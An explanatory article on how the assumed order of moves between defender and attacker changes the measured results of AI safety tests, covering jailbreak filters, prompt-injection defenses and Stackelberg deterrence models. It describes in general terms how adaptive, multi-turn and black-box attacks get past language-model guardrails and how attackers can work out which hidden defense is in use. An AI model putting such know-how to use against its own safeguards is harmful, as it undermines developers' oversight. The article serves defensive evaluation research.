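# Who moves last in AI safety evaluations, and how the assumed order of moves changes the result

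## What does it mean to say that one side moves last in a safety test?

The AI safety evaluations discussed here test whether a protective measure keeps working when somebody tries to make it fail. They are structured like a game between two players, a defender and an attacker. The defender builds or runs the measure, and might be a developer who puts a filter in front of a chatbot or a team that removes dangerous knowledge from a model. In deployment, the attacker may be anyone with an internet connection. In a test, a researcher, a program or a file of old attacks stands in for that person. The result depends on how good the measure is and on the order of moves, meaning who has to commit first, who acts after seeing that commitment, and whether anyone may act again.

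Jailbreak defenses are meant to stop users from getting a language model to produce output that its developer has prohibited. Prompt-injection defenses are meant to stop an outsider from redirecting a model that is working for someone else by planting instructions in a web page or an email. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text or images that lets a detector recognize them later, possibly after people have edited them. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds some piece of knowledge, or behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. People who evaluate protocols for supervising untrusted AI systems must also decide who knows the protocol and who acts last.

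### A filter and a list of old prompts

Suppose a company builds a filter to block harmful requests to its chatbot and tests it on 1,000 jailbreak prompts that other people published a year earlier. If 20 get through, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 2 percent. If the company can tolerate 5 percent, its safety margin, the tolerable rate minus the measured one, is 3 percentage points. A negative margin would mean that the filter lets through more attacks than the company can tolerate.

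A move in this game is a choice by one side, such as which filter to build or which prompts to send. A commitment is a choice that a player cannot change once the other side responds to it. The old prompts were a commitment because nobody rewrote them when the filter appeared. The company's engineers could download them, see which ones slipped past an early version, adjust the filter and try again until few were left, so the defender moved last. Game theorists call this a best response, the choice that serves a player best against a given choice by the other. Once the filter goes live, the attacker moves last. The filter is now the commitment, at least until the next update, and anyone who wants to get past it can try different wordings and keep the ones that work. The 2 percent is accurate for a test in which the defender moves last, but the company never measured the result when the attacker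 does.

Something close to this happened in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten publicly available filters on 1,445 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections, and 145 were new. The best filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly, but 33.8 percent of the new ones. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, so the filter must have let through between 64 and 71 percent of the harmful ones. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the margin is about minus 60 points.

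Young suspects that the public prompts were in the filters' training data, which would make the filters' developers last movers, even if unintentionally. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because about half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research work, and such requests may be harder to detect. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points between the two sets, which is slight evidence against this alternative explanation, though a filter with a modest score on the old prompts has less room to fall. Developers sometimes confirm the overlap themselves. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a compact filter, discloses that the model's training data included part of a Russian prompt-injection test set, and warns readers not to treat its recall of 0.999 (the share of attacks it caught) as an independent estimate.

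### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses attacks fixed before the defense existed or chosen without regard to it. Young's new prompts are also a static test, since they were not aimed at any particular filter. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs or searches for against the particular defense under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defenses for image classifiers, adds the condition that the attacker starts work after the defender has completely specified the defense.

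Static tests are common because they are repeatable and take few resources to run. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) notes that two standard collections, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench, rely on fixed prompts and so on the unstated assumption that attackers do not adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues say that people who propose language-model defenses commonly reuse such collections. The team broke most of the 12 defenses it studied once it adapted its attacks.

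A borderline case arises when a tester runs a stock attack program against a new defense. The program does search against that defense, but nobody has checked whether the defense disables that kind of search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of gradient masking. Many attack programs follow gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the model's output. A defense that scrambles the gradients makes these programs fail, but the inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker could find them by another method. The paper concludes that surviving non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient, and of very limited value as evidence.

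An attacker's search matters even when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a failure. An attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random, and may need only one. Cryptographers can sometimes avoid this problem with a proof that covers every possible attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that no such information-theoretic proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so many protections are relied on because they seem to work, and they may fail when attackers change their techniques.

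### Sequence, knowledge and repetition

Whoever designs a safety test decides the order of moves, what each side knows, and whether either side can move again, often without writing these decisions down.

The order of moves depends on what each side knows when it chooses, not only on when it chooses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, two firms plan marketing campaigns. One may commit months before the other, but if neither learns the other's plan before choosing its own, their moves count as simultaneous. The company with the filter therefore moved last only if its engineers had seen the old prompts or had trained the filter on data that contained them. If they had kept the prompts locked away until they finished the filter, neither side would have moved last, even though the dates would be the same. That test would be fairer but still easier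 than deployment, because the people who wrote the prompts knew nothing about the filter either.

How much an attacker gains from acting later depends on what it knows about the defense. An attacker with white-box access can see all of a system's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. There are grades in between, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish a black-box attacker who sees the model's numerical scores from one who sees only the finished text. Even an attacker who sees only the text can benefit from moving last, because it learns a little about the defender's choices from each query and, with enough queries, can adapt to a filter without ever seeing its code.

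Security engineers have long held that a tester should assume the attacker knows how the system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and hold that nobody can reasonably expect a defense algorithm to stay secret, even from an attacker with only black-box access.

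A defender may keep small secrets if they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract them by querying. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A tester who follows Kerckhoffs's principle therefore treats the design as a commitment that the attacker has already seen, and keeps only the key hidden.

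Repetition also changes results. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per battle. Attacks on the three defending models succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of battles when only the first round was counted, and in 7.9 to 16.8 percent over 15 rounds, with the rates still rising at the cutoff. (These rates are per battle, so one success in fifteen attempts counts as one success; a rate per attempt would be much lower.) More tries alone do not explain the rise. On three of the scenarios, an attacker that remembered its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while an attacker without that memory won none of 36 with the same 15 tries. Memory also helped the defending side. When the defending model could keep the earlier exchanges, successful attacks fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54.

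Defenders can also move again between tests. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that companies patch the models they host as new attacks come out, often without reporting the change, so a published result may describe a version that no longer exists. Similarly, if a research team repairs its defense after an evaluation, the attacks from that evaluation predate the repaired version. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore counts an attack as adaptive only if it accounts for the new version.

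### "Who goes first and is the game repeated?"

The question comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err, usually photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice. Dozens of papers had proposed defenses, but many of them did not make clear what rules the attacker and defender had to follow.

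Gilmer and colleagues argue that the defender has a significant advantage when the attacker goes first, using a procedure for producing attacks that never consults the defender's model. However clever the procedure, it defines a fixed probability distribution over inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and train a new model that handles them better. If the procedure does depend on the defender's model, retraining the model also changes the attacks, and there is no longer a fixed distribution to learn. They think this difference had already caused problems in the field. Several groups had built detectors that identified adversarial examples by their statistics, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have avoided this cycle.

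The first half of the argument depends on two conditions. First, the defender must be able to get samples of the attacks. Young's new prompts were written without regard to the filters, so they came from a distribution that a filter could in principle learn, but the best of the ten filters let most of the harmful ones through. Second, the attacks must differ enough from ordinary use that a filter can block them without turning away honest customers. A harmful request written as business correspondence may not differ enough.

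A test need not always give the attacker full knowledge and the last move. Gilmer and colleagues object to unrealistic attackers as much as to unstated rules. They note that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a forbidden image, which would leave the attacker very few chances to probe the defender's model. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, adds that it is usually too pessimistic to assume an attacker is always present and too optimistic to assume one never is. In a comparison of image classifiers that the paper reproduces, one hardened model was a better choice than the unprotected one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. The paper gives less detail on the attacker's knowledge. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, object that it hardly goes beyond white-box and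 black-box. They sort what an attacker may know into information about the model, the data, the training and the defense.

For the defender's options, Gilmer and colleagues point to an older distinction between reactive and proactive defense, from *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014). In a reactive arms race, the attacker studies the classifier and finds a way around it, the designer studies the new attacks and retrains the classifier or gives it new features to look for, and the cycle repeats. Spam filtering and malware detection have developed this way. A proactive designer acts as the attacker before release, using an explicit model of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and fixes the weaknesses found. Biggio and colleagues claim only that this typically slows each step of the race, because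 attackers need more time and skill to succeed.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) mentions abstract models in which a defender who keeps learning from past attacks can compete with one who tries to anticipate new ones. Whether reacting is good enough depends largely on how much harm a single failure does and how quickly the defender can respond. The operator of a spam filter can let a new trick through for a day and retrain the filter overnight. A developer who releases a model's weights for download cannot change those copies later, so they have to anticipate attacks before release.

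## How much can the order of moves alone change the result?

The effect of order alone can be isolated by keeping the available defenses and attacks fixed and changing only who chooses first. In this example, a company can build either of two defenses, D1 or D2, and attackers can use either of two kinds of attack, A1 or A2. Each entry in this table is an attack success rate per attempt.

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
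|---|---|---|
| Defense D1 | 10% | 80% |
| Defense D2 | 60% | 20% |

The company, as defender, wants the attack success rate to be low, and the attacker wants it to be high. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game with the rate as the defender's loss. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) describes image classification as such a game, in which the defender looks for the best classifier and a strong adversary designs the optimal attack on that specific classifier. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) does the same for language models, except that the two sides compete over a score between −1 and 1 that a second model gives each answer.

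The table leaves out how well each defense serves honest users. If only the attack success rate counted, the company could refuse every request and score zero. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, a platform for testing prompt-injection defenses, measured something close to this. A detector called Attention-Tracker let through about 1 percent of even their strongest attacks, but with nobody attacking, the average score on users' tasks was 15 percent, against 74 percent with no defense. The example therefore assumes that D1 and D2 are equally useful. (If the two sides care about different things, the game is no longer zero-sum, and committing first can even help.)

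### One table, several verdicts

Say the company can tolerate an attack success rate of 30 percent. It builds D1, tests it on A1 alone and measures 10 percent, which gives a safety margin of +20 points.

If the defender responds last, the attacker commits to a kind of attack, the company sees which one, and then it picks a defense. Against A1 it would pick D1, for a rate of 10 percent, and against A2 it would pick D2, for a rate of 20 percent. An attacker who expects this chooses A2, so the result is 20 percent. This is the maximin value, the highest rate the attacker can guarantee when the defender responds last. The margin is +10 points, so the company still passes.

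Now the company commits to a defense first, and the attacker responds. If the company commits to D1, the attacker uses A2 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If it commits to D2, the attacker uses A1 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. D2 is the better commitment, and 60 percent is the minimax value, the lowest attack success rate the defender can guarantee when the attacker moves last. The margin is now −30 points, although the defenses and attacks are no different from before.

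The duality gap is the minimax value minus the maximin value, here 40 points, and it measures the advantage of moving last. A company that trusted its first test would do even worse. It would have shipped D1, and attackers would have moved to A2, for a rate of 80 percent and a margin of −50 points. Of the 70 points between the measured 10 percent and the actual 80, 10 arise because the test used A1 when A2 was the attacker's better commitment, 40 are the duality gap, and 20 come from shipping the wrong defense.

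Averaging over attacks can also favor the wrong defense in real tests. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) ran nine kinds of jailbreak against the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with various filters around it. The version of GuardReasoner that reads the prompt before the model does had the lowest average attack success rate, 13.5 percent. But X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that adapts as the conversation goes on, succeeded against it 92 percent of the time, about as often as with no filter (91 percent). GradientCuff had a slightly higher average, 14.8 percent, but its worst result, also against X-Teaming, was 64 percent.

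Averaging over nine attacks assumes an attacker who picks one at random without looking at the filter. Against this attacker, both filters stay at least 15 points below a 30 percent tolerance, and GuardReasoner looks slightly better. Against an attacker who picks the attack after seeing the filter, both exceed the tolerance, GuardReasoner by 62 points and GradientCuff by 34. A company choosing between the two on security alone should prefer GradientCuff if it expects the second kind of attacker, though it should not feel safe with either.

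### Why moving last never hurts

In a zero-sum game the maximin value can never exceed the minimax value. The proof takes a few lines. Write L(d, a) for the success rate of attack a against defense d. Then for every defense d and every attack a,

min over d′ of L(d′, a) ≤ L(d, a) ≤ max over a′ of L(d, a′).

The left-hand inequality holds because the best defense against a does at least as well as d. The right-hand one holds because the best attack on d does at least as well as a. Now drop the middle term. What remains on the left depends only on a, and what remains on the right depends only on d, and the inequality holds for every pair. So it holds for the attack that makes the left side largest and the defense that makes the right side smallest:

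max over a of min over d of L(d, a) ≤ min over d of max over a of L(d, a).

The left side is the maximin value and the right side is the minimax value. Karlin and Peres (2015) explain in *Game Theory, Alive* why the maximin value cannot be larger than the minimax value. One player can guarantee gaining at least the maximin value, the other can guarantee losing no more than the minimax value, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

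The inequality allows the gap to be zero. Suppose D2 let through 5 percent of A1 attacks instead of 60. D2 would then be the better defense against both attacks, so the company would choose it in either order, and the attacker would choose A2, which would get through 20 percent of the time. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point, meaning that neither side would want to change its choice after seeing the other's. The order matters when the best defense depends on the attack, which is why a specialist like D1 can look good in one test and bad in another.

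A defense that stops every attack would remove the gap, because it would make no difference who moves last. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could get a model to reveal secrets from its instructions. A deterministic filter on the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks, while each defense that relied on the model's own judgment eventually allowed a serious leak. The filter may stop every attack, but it did so well partly because the task was narrow. A program can check an answer for a known secret much more easily than it can check whether an answer is harmful.

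For a measured gap, an older experiment with images is convenient, because its attacks stayed fixed while the defenses varied. Sharma (2021), in *Game Theory For Adversarial Attacks And Defenses*, writes of the attacker's "last mover advantage" and reports how accurately four image classifiers labeled pictures that an attack program had altered to fool one of the four. Each classifier did badly on the pictures aimed at it and fairly well on the rest. If the defender picks a classifier after seeing which set of pictures is coming, the attacker's best set causes errors on about 18 percent of them. If the attacker picks the set after seeing the classifier, the defender's best choice errs on about 68 percent. The gap is close to 50 points, even larger than in the invented example. (These rates include the mistakes that the classifiers make on unaltered pictures, roughly one in ten.)

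### What a hidden draw can recover

The company does not have to commit to one defense. For each request it could draw at random between D1 and D2, with fixed probabilities, and keep the outcome of the draw to itself. Such a plan is a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability of D1. An attacker who always uses A1 then succeeds at a rate of

10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p percent,

and one who always uses A2 succeeds at a rate of

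80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p percent.

As p rises, A1 succeeds less often and A2 succeeds more often. The attacker will use whichever succeeds more often, so the company does best where the two are equal, at p = 4/11. Both attacks then succeed 41.8 percent of the time. Karlin and Peres use this equalizing method to solve games of this size. The margin is −11.8 points, which is still a failure but is 18 points better than the margin from committing openly to D2.

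The attacker can likewise guarantee a success rate of 41.8 percent, whichever defense it meets, by using A1 with probability 6/11 and A2 with probability 5/11. Since the defender can keep the rate from rising above 41.8 percent, the 40-point gap falls to zero.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, says that the maximin and minimax values are equal in any finite two-player zero-sum game if both sides may use mixed strategies. Their common value is called the value of the game. The result holds even if each side knows the other's probabilities, as long as neither sees the other's draw before acting. The company could therefore publish its 4/11 probability and lose nothing. In the lecture notes *AI, Games, and Markets*, Kroer (2024) likewise says that in a zero-sum game, a leader who commits first to a possibly randomized strategy gets the same solution as when both sides choose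 at once.

"Finite" means that each side has a finite list of options, but an attacker who can alter a picture in endlessly many ways has no such list. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the gap still closes in the game between an image classifier and an attacker who can move each input up to a fixed distance. The proof requires technical conditions, such as a bounded loss, and the defender may be able to get arbitrarily close to the optimum but not reach it.

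The paper motivates the result with an example small enough to check by hand. Half of the data points have the label −1 and all sit at 0 on a line. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between positions −1 and 1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers. One labels only the points left of −½ as +1, and the other labels only the points right of ½ as +1. Without an attack, each classifier mislabels a quarter of the points.

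- If the attacker knows which classifier it faces, it can make every point come out wrong, by pulling the +1 points toward the middle and pushing the −1 points to the side that this classifier labels +1.
- If the defender flips a hidden coin between the two classifiers, the +1 points are still lost, but the attacker has to guess which way to push the −1 points and guesses wrong half the time. The error rate is 3/4.
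- If the attacker commits to pushing them all to the right, and the defender knows it, the defender uses the classifier that looks only to the left, and the error rate falls to 1/2.

The attacker can prevent that last result by flipping its own coin for each point. The error rate then returns to 3/4, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Measurements on Sharma's four classifiers show how much a hidden random choice can reduce errors. If the defender picked one of the four with equal probability, and the attacker had to choose one of four sets of pictures without seeing the pick, the attacker's best set would cause errors on about 37 percent of pictures, compared with 68 percent for the best single classifier. The 37 percent figure applies only to an attacker limited to those four sets. An attacker who knew about the random choice could try to make pictures that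 fool several classifiers at once.

Everything here depends on the draw staying hidden. Suppose the attacker of the original example can see, before each attempt, whether it faces D1 or D2. It uses A2 against D1 and A1 against D2, and succeeds at a rate of

(4/11 × 80) + (7/11 × 60) = 67.3 percent.

When the attacker sees every draw, the margin is −37.3 points, worse than using D2 alone, because the company uses its weaker commitment 4/11 of the time and the attacker still knows which commitment it faces. If the attacker sees only some of the draws, the margin falls between this and the margin when it sees none. With these numbers, the mixture beats D2 alone as long as the attacker sees the draw on fewer than five in seven attempts.

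| Order of moves | Defense in use | Attack success rate | Margin at 30% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test on A1 only | D1 | 10% | +20 |
| Defender responds last | D2, in response to A2 | 20% | +10 |
| Neither sees the other's draw | D1 with probability 4/11 | 41.8% | −11.8 |
| Attacker responds last | D2 | 60% | −30 |
| Attacker sees each draw first | D1 with probability 4/11 | 67.3% | −37.3 |
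| Attacker responds last | D1 | 80% | −50 |

The verdict changes between the second and third rows, but the point where it changes depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 50 percent, the hidden mixture would also pass, while at 15 percent only the static test would. For any tolerance from 20 percent up to just under 60, a company with one fixed defense passes if it moves last and fails if the attacker moves last.

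### Why deployed models often miss the conditions of the theorem

By von Neumann's theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter if developers randomize over defenses, attackers never see which defense was drawn, and both sides know all the options and can find the best among them. Each of these conditions often fails for deployed language models, so evaluators can't assume that the order is irrelevant.

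Many users typically face the same model behind the same filters. In the terms of the example, the company has put all its probability on one row, so the relevant figure is 60 or 80 percent, not 41.8. Language models choose their words partly at random, which does not lower this figure because each entry in the table is already an average over that randomness, and an attacker picks the column with the highest average.

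Published models of the game disagree about who moves last. A chatbot reads the prompt before it answers, which may suggest that the defender does. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on training an attacking and a defending language model against each other, describes a sequential game in this order, with the attacker's prompt first and the defender's answer second. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) makes the defender the leader and the attacker the follower, on the grounds that the attacker always optimizes against the defender's specific output.

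The disagreement is mostly about what to count as a move. Within one exchange, the model moves last. But it answers by a rule that the developer set in training, and an attacker who can try many prompts is choosing a best response to that rule. When measuring a safety margin, it is better to count the rule as the move, since the rule is what the developer tested and shipped. The distinction would not matter if the rule gave the best possible answer to every prompt. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves a result of this kind: at an exact equilibrium of its game, the defender's answers to any prompt are safe on average. The paper also notes that such an equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

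A company could switch among several filters at random, but attackers may be able to tell which one they are facing. Geng and colleagues' adaptive attack has only black-box access, yet it can distinguish a defense that detected the planted text from a model that read the text and ignored it, and it revises its next attempt accordingly. The same clues could reveal which of two filters is in use if they fail in different ways, so a defense that relies on keeping the choice secret also needs a test of whether attackers can work it out.

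Retries weaken the mixture even when every draw stays hidden. The 41.8 percent is the attacker's success rate per attempt. If the company makes a fresh draw for each attempt and the attacker needs only one success, an attacker with five attempts succeeds about 93 percent of the time. The theorem still applies to this longer game, but the value of the game is much higher, and a tolerance set per attempt is a poor guide to it.

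The minimax value also idealizes the attacker. It assumes that the attacker finds the best possible attack, whereas a test measures only the best attack that somebody found within a budget. A search that stops early therefore underestimates the attack success rate and makes the defense look safer than it is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks on the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13 percent of the time when the attacker could make 150 queries and 34 percent of the time at the full query budget. With a tolerance of 30 percent, the margin falls from +17 points to −4, although the attacker moved last in both cases.

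*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* found the same pattern at much lower rates. For the sandwich defense, the share of attacks that leaked something rose from 0.4 percent over 25 rounds to 3.8 percent over 277. A company with a 30 percent tolerance would not care about that increase, but it might care that the severity of the worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1. The paper warns that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risk significantly overestimating a defense.

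The hardest condition to meet is that the table must be complete. Suppose somebody invents an attack A3 that succeeds 90 percent of the time against both D1 and D2. The maximin value, the minimax value and the value of the hidden mixture all rise to 90 percent, and moving last gives neither side an advantage until the defender finds a new defense. Adding an attack to the table can raise these values but never lower them. The proof by Meunier and colleagues avoids this problem for images because the attacker, despite having infinitely many options, cannot move any input farther than the fixed distance. Nobody has a comparable limit for what a person might write to a chatbot.

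Results from Geng and colleagues suggest how misleading a results table can be when it omits adaptive attacks. They tested PISanitizer, which removes planted instructions from a text before the model reads it, and SecAlign++, which trains the model to resist them. PISanitizer looked slightly better against a standard attack assembled from known tricks, letting through 4 percent on average to SecAlign++'s 7 percent. Against the adaptive attack, PISanitizer let through 86 percent and SecAlign++ 21 percent. With a tolerance of 30 percent, PISanitizer's margin falls from +26 points to −56, while SecAlign++'s falls from +23 to +9.

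The adaptive attack writes different text for each defense, so the 82 points that PISanitizer lost already include the attacker's response and are not a duality gap. The results cannot show how PISanitizer would do if its developers could study the new attacks and reply. SecAlign++ does not win outright either, because it lowered the average score on users' tasks from 74 to 58 percent without any attack. Its remaining 9 points of margin may also depend on the model used to search for attacks. That model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is small by current standards, and a stronger one might well find more attacks that work.

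## When does it help the defender to commit first?

Committing first helps a defender when the attacker sees the commitment and responds by attacking less or choosing a less harmful target. In a zero-sum game the defender can't gain this way, because each side's loss is the other's equal gain. But real attackers use up time and computing and have accounts banned, and the defending company doesn't gain what they lose. When the attacker's payoff includes these losses, the game is no longer zero-sum, and moving first can be better for the defender than moving last.

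### From rival firms to airport patrols

The idea comes from economics, where Heinrich von Stackelberg in 1934 described two firms selling the same good. The leader fixes its output first, and the follower sees it and responds. Suppose the price is 4,000 minus total output, and production is free. If both firms choose at once, each makes about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. If the leader commits to 2,000 units first, the follower's best response is to make 1,000, and the leader earns 2 million while the follower earns 1 million.

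The leader gains because the follower produces less in response. But once the follower has settled on 1,000 units, the leader could earn more, 2.25 million, by cutting its output to 1,500. A follower who expected this would produce more than 1,000 units, so the leader gains only if it can't change its output later. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling with the general conditions that the commitment must be irreversible and that the leader must communicate it reliably to the rival.

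The same logic applies to security. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a small game whose numbers fit a company deciding whether to monitor its users for abuse. Each entry below is the company's payoff followed by the attacker's. (The attacker's payoffs in the second row are lower by 1 than in the original, so that staying away is always worth zero. This changes none of the attacker's choices.)

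| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Don't monitor | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Monitor | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

Monitoring lowers the company's payoff by 1 whatever the attacker does. If both sides choose at once, the company therefore doesn't monitor, the attacker attacks, and the company's payoff is 1. Moving last doesn't help the company, because its best response to either choice is not to monitor, and the attacker knows this.

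If the company visibly commits to monitoring, the attacker stays away and the company gets 2. It does better by monitoring a random half of all accounts. An attacker who can't tell which half expects to gain nothing, and would expect a loss if the company monitored slightly more. The company gets about 2.5, compared with 1 from moving last. As with the two firms, the company will be tempted to break its commitment, since monitoring looks like wasted money when nobody attacks.

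A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in the simultaneous game. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as those from the Nash equilibria of that game, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. The main reason is simple: the leader could always commit to its Nash strategy, and may find something better. (Ties complicate the proof, because a follower who is indifferent between two replies might choose the one that is worse for the leader.)

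This theorem compares committing first with moving simultaneously, not with moving last. In the earlier example, openly committing to the best mixture of defenses D1 and D2 holds attackers to 41.8 percent, but responding last would hold them to 20 percent.

How hard it is to find the best commitment depends on what the leader knows about the follower. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader facing one follower with known payoffs can compute it efficiently. For each possible reply, the leader finds the best mixed strategy that makes that reply the follower's best response, then picks the best of these strategies. In the monitoring game, the best strategy that leads the attacker to attack is never to monitor, worth 1 to the defender, and the best one that keeps the attacker away is to monitor half the time, worth 2.5. When the leader is unsure which of several kinds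 of follower it faces, as a company with anonymous users usually is, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, a program based on the Stackelberg model, to randomize road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service uses a similar program to assign marshals to flights. Both programs treat the problem as a security game, in which a defender spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker picks one to attack. The attacker may have watched long enough to learn how often each target is guarded, but doesn't know which ones are guarded that day.

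Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games, the defender should use the same strategy whether or not the attacker has been watching, because the defender's optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The proof assumes that if a patrol can cover some set of targets, it can also cover any part of that set. Airport checkpoints meet this condition. Air marshals don't naturally meet it, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back, but in randomly generated games of that sort the result failed less than 6 percent of the time.

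The result fails much more often when the attacker can hit several targets at once. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a defender with a single guard faces an attacker who will hit two of three targets. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked, or 10 if it is guarded. An attack on either of the others loses the defender 3, or nothing if that target is guarded. Against an attacker who watches, the defender should guard the first target two thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both attacks elsewhere, for an expected loss of 5. Against one who doesn't watch, the first target will be hit anyway, so the guard should never go there, and the expected loss is 12.5.

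With these payoffs, a defender who prepares for a watchful attacker but meets an unwatchful one loses about 12.8 instead of 12.5, while a defender who makes the opposite mistake loses 12.5 instead of 5. In this example, at least, it is much safer to assume the attacker is watching. A public AI service resembles this case more than the single-target one, since many people can attack different weaknesses at once.

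### Deterring the search for a vulnerability

Researchers have begun to use Stackelberg games for AI security, including for unlearning. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply one to a race between a company and an attacker to find the same vulnerability. (The paper also gives conditions under which repeated testing and repair eventually cover every attack in a finite set.)

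The company moves first and fixes two rates:

- m, the rate at which its own testing finds and removes the vulnerability before anyone exploits it
- μ, the rate at which it repairs the vulnerability once an attacker is exploiting it

The attacker sees both rates and then chooses a, its search effort. Three more numbers describe its situation:

- r, its rate of discovery per unit of effort, so that it finds the vulnerability at rate ra
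- v, what each unit of time with a working exploit is worth to it
- c, what each unit of effort costs it

Both searches are memoryless, which means that the chance of success in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the search has lasted. The attacker therefore wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). If it wins, the exploit works for an average time of 1/μ. Its expected payoff is

U(a) = (v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

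To find the best response, differentiate with respect to a:

U′(a) = vrm/(μ(ra + m)²) − c.

Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, so if the first unit isn't worth its cost, no effort is. At a = 0 the derivative is vr/(mμ) − c, which is zero or negative exactly when

mμ ≥ vr/c.

This is the deterrence condition. If it fails, the attacker raises its effort until the derivative reaches zero, which gives

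a* = (1/r) × [√(vrm/(cμ)) − m].

Substituting this into the probability of winning the race gives a compromise probability of

p* = 1 − √(mμ ÷ (vr/c)).

Suppose vr/c = 2 and the company's discovery rate is m = 0.5. The table shows what happens as the company commits to faster repair. The last column is the average time that an exploit works, counting races the attacker loses as zero.

| Repair rate μ | Attacker's search rate ra | Compromise probability | Average compromise time |
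|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The company's own testing is the same in all three rows. Faster repair prevents compromises only because the attacker sees that an exploit wouldn't last long and searches less, or not at all.

A company that waited for the attacker to move would lose this deterrent effect. It wouldn't pay for faster repair in response to a very small search effort, so such an effort would be profitable and the attacker would make one. To deter attackers more than its existing defenses do, the company therefore has to spend money before an attack justifies the expense.

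The amount of attacking a company sees can be a misleading guide to its risk of compromise. With μ = 1, raising m from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the attacker's search rate from about 0.35 to 0.5, because the attacker has to search faster to compete with the defender. The probability of compromise still falls from 78 to 50 percent.

Testers can be misled in a different way, because they are paid to attack and nothing deters them. Suppose a red team searches at a rate of 0.5 against the company in the last row of the table. It will win half of its races, although the attackers in the model would stay away. So a test that gives the attacker the last move can still be unrealistic, because a tester who must attack can make a defense look worse than it is. To get credit for deterrence, however, a company needs evidence about what attackers gain and spend, which an attack success rate doesn't include.

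The deterrence condition also depends on when the attacker pays. In the model it buys all its effort upfront, even if the race ends quickly. Suppose it paid as it went, at ca per unit of time until somebody found the vulnerability. The expected bill would be ca/(ra + m), and the expected payoff would be

a(vr/μ − c)/(ra + m).

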